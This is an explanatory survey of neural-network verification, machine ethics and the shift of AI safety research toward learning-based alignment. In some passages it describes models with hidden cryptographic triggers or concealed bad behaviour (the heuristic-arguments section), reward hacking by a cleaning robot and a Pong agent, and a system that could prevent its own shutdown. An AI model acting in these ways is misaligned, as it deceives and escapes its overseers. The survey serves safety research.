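Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. In 2026 the winner was α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, which combines linear bounds with case-splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the questions concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and without those its success rate is 91%. These are its results on six of the 24 sets of questions, from the report by Ladner and colleagues:

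| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Picture recognition with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
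| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much better since Reluplex. Three tools answered all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had run out of time on five of them. The winner took about two seconds on many of them, though it also had much better hardware.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, yet the winning tool settled every question about it. Only one pixel could change in some of those questions, while every pixel could change in the transformer questions. The designers of the transformer questions had also removed any that a basic method could answer. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply their internal values by one another, which makes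 tight bounds harder to find than for a plain ReLU network. Verification can also bring bad news. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign networks robust around even a single picture.

A verdict from these tools is weaker evidence than the proof of seL4, because a user generally has to trust the whole verifier and not just a small proof checker. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's proofs are hard to check because the people who designed the questions had tried to leave out any with counterexamples, which would expose a false proof.

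Rounding is a weak point here, as it was in Certigrad, because most verification algorithms treat a network's arithmetic as exact. In earlier years the organisers allowed a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. They tightened the rules in 2026 and eventually want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, even though its developers had the AI system Claude write it over two months.

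### Language models: too large, and no specification

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Some newer models with public weights have about a trillion, and the leading companies no longer publish the size of their best models. Standard verifiers must fit a network's weights and the matrices for its bounds in the memory of a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from the training of large models to get around this limit. More memory doesn't make the bounds tighter, though. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tighter bounds for transformers, with a larger advantage in deeper networks.

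Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended verification to GPT-2, an early language model, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. They checked whether an attention head, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on, stays focused on the same word when the input changes slightly. Other researchers had found two heads in GPT-2 that seemed to do the same job, spotting repeated names. For the smallest change they tested, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one, a difference that inspecting single sentences doesn't reveal.

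A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and the main tests changed those numbers by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The original sentence is therefore the only one in the certified region, and the other points there don't correspond to any text. Certifying each example took about 45 minutes on the largest model, and the results for several layers rely on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then enlarged for safety.

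Even with an instant verifier for networks of any size, a developer would still have to decide which property to check. Robustness to small changes makes sense for photographs, because a slightly different photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian. But in text, adding the word "not" to a question is a small change that should change the answer. A developer could ask for a proof that the model never prints a certain password, but the model could meet that precise requirement and still spell the password backwards. Nobody has a formula for the rules that matter most, such as "never help anyone build a weapon".

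Suppose the opposite, that somebody wrote an exact formula for harmful text but no verifier could handle a large model. Developers could still use the formula to test billions of answers and block the harmful ones. Size and specification are therefore separate problems. Faster hardware and better algorithms help verifiers handle larger models, and the competition shows steady progress there, but they don't help anyone write the specification.

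One of the competition's two sentence classifiers detects when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The designers took such a question, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each into numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the results and asked for a proof that the classifier treats every point in the box as the same kind of question. Such a proof doesn't cover rephrasings that fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produces the numbers is by far the larger network, and it remains unverified.

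### Shorter proofs through understanding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a large set of arithmetic operations. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned, might give them a shortcut. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. The task is nearly the same as finding the larger of two numbers, but the transformers learned how to do it in training instead of running a program someone had written. Jason Gross had attended MIRI's 2016 workshop on formal verification.

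The aim was to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and four places in the list, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. If a researcher finds that the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, they can instead check, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention, and check separately that the network copies each number correctly. The proof also has to allow for everything in the network that doesn't fit this description.

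Gross and colleagues found that understanding a network made proofs about its accuracy shorter. They could also use the proofs to grade explanations, because a proof based on a faithful explanation should guarantee an accuracy close to the network's actual accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because researchers have few other objective tests of whether they have understood a network. It also lists two follow-up papers.

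The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. The real weights differ from the algorithm in the explanation by many small amounts with no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume that all these differences have the worst possible effect at once, so the guarantee soon becomes weak. This is the interval problem again, and it is likely to be far worse in a large model. The networks in the experiment had only one layer and lacked some standard components of a language model.

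*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proposes a more limited kind of verification. The method extracts the part of a transformer responsible for a narrow task and turns claims about that part, such as that a certain connection is necessary, into statements an automatic solver can check. The results hold only for a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. The method is therefore useful for testing a claim about how a model works, but it can't rule out bad behaviour on inputs outside that set.

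### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It uses heuristic arguments, which are based on the structure of the network, as a proof would be, but give a best estimate instead of a guaranteed limit and can be overturned by later evidence.

Suppose there are 10,000 unexplained deviations, and each changes the output by up to 0.001 in either direction. A proof has to allow for a total change of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If nothing suggests that the deviations are related, a heuristic argument can treat their directions as random, and the total is then typically no more than about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. That estimate is a hundred times tighter, but it is badly wrong if the deviations are related in a way that nobody has noticed. This is a serious weakness for safety,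 because a model that hides bad behaviour is the kind whose deviations might be related.

One use of heuristic arguments is to estimate how often a model will do something very rare and very bad. Testing is poor at this because a million random tests will almost certainly find nothing if the model fails once in a billion inputs. A model might also contain a trigger that works like a cryptographic code, so nobody could find the input that activates it. A heuristic argument could still estimate how often the trigger would fire by treating the code as random.

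ARC's Jacob Hilton described the results so far in a talk, *Low probability estimation*. Methods that use a model's internals gave better estimates than plain random sampling. But the most accurate ones searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected for the search, so they depended on finding such inputs. The methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity were closer to ARC's original idea but less accurate.

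The team has since turned to theory and simpler networks. Its central conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes the current goal as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling.

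Reaching that goal might not be enough for rare disasters. If the failure rate is one in a billion and sampling uses a million inputs, the average squared error of the estimate is about 10⁻¹⁵. Always estimating zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸, so it beats sampling by this measure even though it would never warn anyone of a possible failure.

ARC also needs a way to find the explanations, because no person could write one for a large model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the hope that training could produce them, much as it produces the model. A model learns from its data that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", and training would have to add such facts to the explanation as assumptions. It would also have to avoid adding deception by the model as just another assumption.

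In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to expand the team. The theoretical work has concentrated on untrained networks with random weights. ARC would still have to extend any success to trained networks, because training creates the structure that matters for safety.

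## What became of ethical rules and explicit reasoning as safety measures?

No verifier can prove that a language model will never help anyone build a weapon, partly because nobody has a formula for that rule. Researchers in machine ethics tried to write moral rules as explicit formulas that a program could apply and a person could read. They built working demonstrations for runaway trolleys, aircraft and smart homes, and university researchers still pursue the idea. The companies behind the leading AI systems instead write their principles in ordinary language and train a model to interpret them.

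### Writing "must" and "may" in logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation. Its basic operator is O, and Oφ means that φ ought to be the case. The everyday notions follow from it:

- "must φ" is Oφ
- "must not φ" is O¬φ
- "may φ" is ¬O¬φ, meaning that φ is not forbidden

The simplest versions of this logic break down on ordinary instructions. Suppose the following is true of a hospital robot:

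1. It ought to bring a patient's medicine at noon.
2. It ought to be the case that if it brings the medicine, it records a dose.
3. If it doesn't bring the medicine, it ought not to record a dose.
4. It doesn't bring the medicine.

Lines 1 and 2 imply that the robot ought to record a dose, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought not to. Standard deontic logic rules out conflicting obligations, so these sensible instructions produce a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the robot may do anything.

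Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute avoids this by attaching a condition to every obligation. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler use O(a, t, φ, ψ) to mean that agent a ought at time t to bring about ψ if φ holds. The duty to record a dose then applies only if the robot brings the medicine. When an agent believes φ and believes it has this obligation, the reasoner makes ψ one of the agent's goals.

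In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People would have to choose the ethical code and help with the reasoning. Bringsjord told an audience that the method needs this help because machines are "such dim reasoners".

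### A trolley problem in 39 formulas

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, programmed an old principle for actions that have both good and bad effects. In their test cases, a trolley is about to kill two people. In one case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing the third person in front of it. The reasoner works through both cases as follows:

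1. **Duty.** The programmers give the agent an obligation to save the two people. The agent knows that it is in the situation where this obligation applies, so the reasoner derives that it intends to save them.
2. **Prohibition.** The reasoner finds no rule against switching or pushing.
3. **Balance.** Each death counts as −1. Saving two people at the cost of one is a net gain of 1, which is above the required 0.5.
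4. **Intention.** The reasoner finds no proof that the agent intends the third person's death.
5. **Means.** The program deletes every formula that mentions the third person and checks whether the other two still survive. If the agent switches the trolley, they do, so the death is a side effect and the agent may switch. In the pushing case nothing is left to stop the trolley, so the death is a means of saving the others and the agent may not push.

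The two cases needed 39 and 38 formulas, and each stage of the calculation took about a second or less. The verdicts match how people judged these cases in experiments. But the programmers supplied the obligation and the value of each life, and the system had no way to handle uncertainty. An action passes steps 2 and 4 if the reasoner fails to find a proof against it, so the system permits more when the programmers forget a prohibition.

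The principle also depends on what an agent intends, which is hard to establish for a learned system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs. Under the principle, the first car's action is permissible and the second's is not, although the actions are identical. They concluded that nobody could verify that a complete black box follows the principle. People could ask about its intentions but would have to trust that it answered honestly. Today's language models are much closer to that black box than to the trolley program.

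### The house that would not evacuate

In Britain, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues concentrated on checking ethical reasoners. They used model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system. Dennis and Fisher (2024) look back on several of the group's examples in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*.

One example was an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Its principles, from most to least serious, were to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It could have up to four options: an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The agent was supposed to choose the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. The model checker tried every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it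 had no empty field.

Another was a robot that could step in front of a person walking towards danger. The group used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the ethical code for the test, despite what Dennis and Fisher call their "obvious shortcomings". These laws rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The checker went through every way the robot's options could compare under the laws and confirmed that the robot would break the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second.

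Both results are proofs about how an agent chooses. They don't cover how it knows that a field is empty, because the reasoner, like a shield, takes that fact as input.

The group's smart home shows that rules can also fail when all the facts are right. The home can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. It is night, and there is a fire. The model contains these rules:

- People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime.
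- People leave if the home starts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or there is no danger.

Safety is worth +10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity. Turning on the lights and starting the evacuation therefore scores 9, and any sensible person would do both. But the home also follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means. The lights count as a bad effect because of their negative score, and they are the means of saving everyone because nobody could see to leave without them. The system therefore ruled out the evacuation.

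Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this. They argue that users asked to approve the rules could easily have missed it too, so the rules still need verification even if users approve them. The original team could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that it would no longer be a cause of the escape. They recommend proving that the program follows its ethical theory, and also checking it on scenarios where people already know the right answer. The second check tests what Russell and colleagues called validity.

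Machine ethicists acknowledged that formal verification was difficult to extend to learned systems. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because of their non-symbolic components. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) still listed the verification of systems that use machine learning as an open question.

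### What the 2015 grants produced

Three of the Future of Life Institute's grants supported related work on moral decisions and explanations. The largest, $275,000, went to Francesca Rossi's project on ranked ethical constraints. Revathi Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi* that the team also planned an engine to resolve conflicts between the constraints.

In Rossi's slides, a program merges a moral ranking of the options with a person's own preferences, and the moral ranking takes priority. Suppose someone wants a home robot to play loud music at night, with quiet music as their second choice and silence as their last. In the moral ranking, loud music comes last because the neighbours are asleep, and the other two options are tied. The merged ranking is quiet music, then silence, then loud music.

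The project's early output was mostly a research agenda. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, by Greene, Rossi and colleagues, won a 2016 conference award for promising new ideas. Rossi already had a post at IBM when that paper appeared and, according to CERN, has since become the company's global leader for AI ethics. Rossi also worked with Rensselaer on *Combining Learning and Reasoning for Embedding Ethical Properties in AI Group Decision Making*, whose title puts learning on an equal footing with reasoning.

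Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke University, which wanted machines to weigh rights and promises as well as consequences, also moved towards learning. Its first main publication proposed frameworks for moral decision-making. At a workshop funded by the Future of Life Institute, the team defended a "bottom-up" approach, which starts from people's judgments instead of a moral theory. Conitzer and colleagues later applied this approach to kidney donation. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, estimated how much weight people gave to factors such as age, and used those weights to break ties in a matching program.

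Manuela Veloso's project at Carnegie Mellon had the most concrete results. Her group already had mobile robots that ran errands around the university's buildings, and in 2016 it published two papers on "verbalization", in which a robot turns the record of its journey into a spoken or written account, in as much detail as the listener wants. The account can be faithful because the robot stores its route explicitly and the program only has to translate it. A language model that explains its own answer has no such record to translate, and its explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

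### Growing an AI instead of proving it safe

Bas Steunebrink, who had criticised proofs for their idealised assumptions, used a grant from the same programme to develop experience-based AI. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) also objected that a system's original goal could be flawed. If the system proved that every change to itself served that goal, the proofs would help it get better at the wrong thing.

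Their alternative starts from a small hand-written "seed" that grows by learning. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, required each self-modification to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. A household robot might add a single rule, that a red light on the stove means the stove is hot, without changing its older rules. It would rely on the new rule only a little at first, then more as the rule's predictions came true, and would drop the rule if they failed.

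Meanwhile, teachers would put the system under pressure to see whether it understood and followed its ethical constraints. They would have to finish before the "deadline of control", the point at which the system could stop people from switching it off.

This avoids the search for proofs, but like any testing, it can miss rare failures, and removing a change after a disaster doesn't undo the damage.

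Steunebrink's example of a working system was AERA, which *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) had described before the grant began. The grant contributed to several conference papers in 2016. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), the team had also drawn up requirements for teaching ethical values but had not yet published them.

Steunebrink co-founded NNAISENSE, which VentureBeat describes as a provider of custom neural networks. The latest works in the bibliography *Bas R. Steunebrink* are from 2022 and include the book *The Road to General Intelligence*. So the wider research on general AI continued for some years, but the method for teaching ethics seems to have remained a proposal.

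Companies now do something loosely similar when they train a model, test it and withdraw it if it behaves badly. But gradient descent adjusts a huge number of weights at once, so although developers can go back to an earlier version, they can't easily remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

The creators of two larger symbolic projects also made claims about safety. Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source general AI project OpenCog, wrote with Joel Pitt in 2012 that developers could make AI friendlier by giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, teaching it ethics and keeping its early self-improvement slow. They presented these as ways to improve the odds, with no guarantee. In 1984 Doug Lenat began Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of common-sense facts and rules. In 2023 he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that such a system is more trustworthy than a language model because people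 can inspect each step of its reasoning, and they suggested combining the two. Inspection does help people find a false premise, but the smart home's builders missed the problem even though they could inspect every step.

### Principles in ordinary language

In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method called constitutional AI. The model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle from a written list, and revises it. It is then trained to give answers like the revised one straight away. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and these comparisons replace some of the human ratings normally used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

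OpenAI published a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution that mostly explains the company's reasons but also includes a few absolute prohibitions. Both companies rank some considerations above others, much as the aircraft's designers did, but they don't translate the ranking into logic.

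The advantage of a language model is that it can handle situations nobody wrote rules for. If the smart home used a capable language model with the instruction "save energy, but put people's safety first", the model would almost certainly turn on the lights, because it has learned from an immense amount of text that people need light to find the door. It could also deal with a blocked staircase or a deaf resident, neither of which appears in the logical model.

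Logical rules and plain-language instructions are harder to compare on ambiguity. A logical rule has exactly one meaning, but it may not be the one its author intended, as in the smart home example. A phrase like "serious harm" can be read in many ways. A well-trained model will usually pick a reasonable reading, but it may pick a different one when someone rewords the request, and a malicious user can keep trying new wordings.

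Compliance with written principles is much harder to check than compliance with formal rules. The model checker covered every combination of landing sites that the aircraft could face, while a developer can only test a language model on a sample of conversations. Anyone can read a constitution, but the model doesn't execute its text as a computer executes a program. The text affects behaviour through training, and only examining the trained model can establish how well the training worked.

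Written logical rules were never a serious competitor for general-purpose assistants, because an assistant has to handle such a wide range of situations. The designers of an aircraft with four places to land, however, can list the options, agree on how to rank them, and get a proof by writing the rules in logic.

### Symbolic safety work in 2025 and 2026

Research on formal machine ethics is active but still small in scale. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking ethical properties throughout an AI's development, which it calls "raising", and resolving conflicts with an adjustable order of priorities and an explanation. It also describes two recent projects that combine reasoning about obligations with formal verification. Priya and Rao added time to deontic logic, so that rules can cover a system's behaviour over a period, and applied automated theorem provers to a loan-prediction system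 and to COMPAS, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith studied a drone whose circumstances change. These systems are narrow, like Dennis and Fisher's examples. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still cites the aircraft study ten years after its publication.

Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, are now used commercially. Since August 2025, Amazon's cloud business has offered a service called Automated Reasoning checks to companies that use language models. A language model translates a company's written policy into logical rules, which employees review. When a chatbot answers a customer, the service translates the answer into the same logic, and a solver checks that it is consistent with the rules.

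The solver is exact, but the translation can introduce errors. Suppose a policy gives parental leave to employees after twelve months, and someone who started last March and took two months off asks whether they qualify. The translator has to decide whether those two months count. If it decides wrongly, the solver will give a correct proof about the wrong case. The method suits leave policies and refund rules, where somebody has already defined most of the categories.

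## Why did most safety researchers move to other approaches?

Safety researchers may have turned to other methods because nobody has defined most of the behaviour that worries them as exactly as a company defines parental leave. Other possible reasons are that deep learning became the dominant approach to AI, that the mathematical work was too slow, and that funders and newcomers preferred different research.

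The shift to other approaches came in 2016 and 2017, well before chatbots made the strength of deep learning obvious. Evidence from those years suggests that researchers moved mainly because of the missing specifications and a growing expectation that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning. At MIRI, the decisive reason was lack of time. Lack of money explains very little, since MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2020.

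### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) drew attention away from proofs by giving machine-learning researchers a list of safety problems they could start on at once. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which therefore helped pay for the paper as well as for three proof projects.

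The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended. It illustrates five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask people about every object.
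- **Safe exploration.** It should try different ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Some of this was familiar, such as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again, which Russell and colleagues had already described. Amodei and colleagues' new contribution was to propose experiments for every problem, using existing kinds of learning system. They admired the proofs about aircraft collision avoidance but wrote that for modern machine learning "formal verification is often not feasible". They described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern systems.

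Their discussion of side effects shows why a proof would have had little to work with. Suppose an engineer wants a formula for "don't disturb things unnecessarily":

1. The formula could penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then try to stop people from moving their own chairs.
2. It could penalise any difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.
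3. It could penalise the robot's control over its surroundings, using a standard measure from information theory. A button that cuts the power to a million homes has only two settings, so by this measure it gives the robot just one bit of control.

All three formulas are precise enough for a verifier to check, but they are wrong. As one alternative, Amodei and colleagues suggested letting robots learn a side-effect penalty from many different tasks.

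*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the reward they received but failed when it differed from what the designer wanted. This was expected, since they had no way to detect the difference. Researchers could compare safety methods by running them in these environments, which MIRI's theory of ideal agents did not allow.

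### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Christiano set out the strategy behind this kind of work in November 2016. He used "prosaic" AI to mean AI that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment research assumes that advanced AI will be built this way, with roughly today's machine-learning methods.

Christiano's argument for working on prosaic AI changed the field's direction, and it required only a modest chance that general AI would be prosaic. He put that chance at more than 10%. If powerful AI arrived soon, it would probably be prosaic, because there would be little time for new ideas. Early safety work would also matter most in that case, since few people would have done any. Christiano guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. Even an AI based on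 new ideas would probably use many of the same techniques.

Researchers could also begin immediately, because the alignment methods under discussion hardly depended on the details of future systems. Some at MIRI replied that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible. Christiano answered that such a claim has to rule out every solution anyone might think of, and that no existing argument came close. If the claim was true, people needed strong evidence for it early, because they would have to agree not to build such systems.

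The two sides also had different goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI's idea of success was a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them. Needing a guarantee is a strong reason to look for proofs, but someone trying to improve the odds can accept a method that works well in experiments.

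In 2016, reinforcement learning could maximise a score that a computer could easily calculate, but nobody, including Christiano, knew how to make it carry out human wishes.

### A backflip without a formula

Seven months later a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on goals that nobody had written down. Their method repeats four steps:

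1. The agent acts, and the program selects pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches each pair and chooses the better clip.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

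exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training raises its score relative to the first. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but people recognise one easily. On a set of standard simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents did well on some games but never got past the first level of *Qbert*.

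Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, which made the method affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

They also found a failure that resembles reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing *Pong* learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the agent optimised that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, but no theorem limits how far a learned reward can depart from what people want. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), started the agent off with demonstrations by human experts, because an agent that plays badly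 produces monotonous clips from which people can teach it very little.

The hardest part of a verification theorem had been writing the requirement, ψ. Preference learning let a neural network supply it instead, so researchers could work on goals that nobody had managed to write as a formula. But the learned requirement was unreadable, and proving that an agent satisfied it would mean much less. Preference learning left the specification problem unsolved but let people make progress anyway, and companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

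### Dewey's 25% and 75%

Daniel Dewey, who wrote the 2015 priorities paper with Russell and Tegmark, was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety by 2017. That year Dewey published a personal assessment of MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", an attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely. This research included the work on trusting successors and on logical uncertainty.

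Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced AI they could not describe well enough to be confident in it. But Dewey doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that description.

Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI systems at roughly 25%. The main reason was that Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. The closest existing theory was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired them, but MIRI hoped its own theory would do much more than that.

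Dewey was also roughly 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. This view drew heavily on Christiano, who had argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. An AI with a roughly correct picture of human wishes would ask people before doing anything drastic, and their answers would improve the picture.

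Dewey also counted it against MIRI that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of its work. Given these doubts, Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance after accounting for that other research.

Academic snobbery is an unlikely explanation for the lack of advocates. MIRI was outside the university system and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey took the possibility of snobbery seriously, having seen philosophers neglect MIRI's decision theory, which Dewey considered a real advance. But the outside reviewers had mostly described MIRI's papers accurately and had found some of them impressive. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction.

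Soares called Dewey's account of MIRI's reasoning decent but corrected some of it. He said MIRI did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proved safe. A serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working or make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would not release it. Soares was more concerned about small early decisions that are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it.

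Soares also thought that Dewey had picked the wrong precedent, and that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought Turing's theory of computation and probability theory were better comparisons, since they help engineers who never implement them directly. Both Yudkowsky and Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, had already made the same argument using chess. Claude Shannon described a perfect player in 1950, 46 years before a practical program beat the world champion.

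When Dewey asked which failures the theory would prevent, MIRI answered that it expected the theory to help with many at once and that particular research problems rarely matched particular failures. This is a reasonable description of basic science, but it left outsiders with no obvious way to test by experiment whether the research was working.

Dewey thought MIRI should continue the work at about its current size, because few others would do it if MIRI stopped and MIRI could use extra money straight away. Open Philanthropy's grant the same year gave MIRI two and a half times as much annually as its 2016 grant. The mathematical approach does not seem to have lacked funding, since its largest institutional supporter increased its giving in the year its own specialist put the chance of success at 10%.

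### MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

MIRI was changing direction too. Taylor et al. (2016) had set out its second research agenda, with eight areas of work on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI's senior staff now expected general AI sooner. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at Go using existing methods, without a great conceptual breakthrough. The staff still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build general AI before 2035.

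According to the same update, MIRI's decision theory researchers had switched from provability to probability, because most of their progress on how an AI can trust its successors had come from probabilistic methods. MIRI was therefore moving away from its most proof-based work for its own technical reasons.

Soares also graded MIRI's progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"):

| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
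|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related theory | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a more capable successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tolerance of errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The grades are one insider's, and the forecasts are low partly because they cover only public results at a time when MIRI was moving people to unpublished work. Still, the grades show that MIRI thought it was doing well on the theory of reasoning and badly on specifying what an AI should value. The lack of a specification hindered the mathematicians as much as everyone else.

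The unpublished work became MIRI's main project. MIRI (2018) described its central aim as finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" to replace gradient descent. Optimization here means searching for whatever best achieves a goal. Gradient descent can find a network that performs almost any task, but people can't easily tell how the network does it or what it is optimizing for. MIRI wanted an equally general search method whose products people could understand and direct from the start. The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein.

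Soares warned that the new method would not be sorting pictures of cats "anytime soon". It did not have to match deep learning in speed or convenience. The team would build software to test its intuitions and revise them quickly. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical abstraction. The programmers often thought about the code in terms of type theory.

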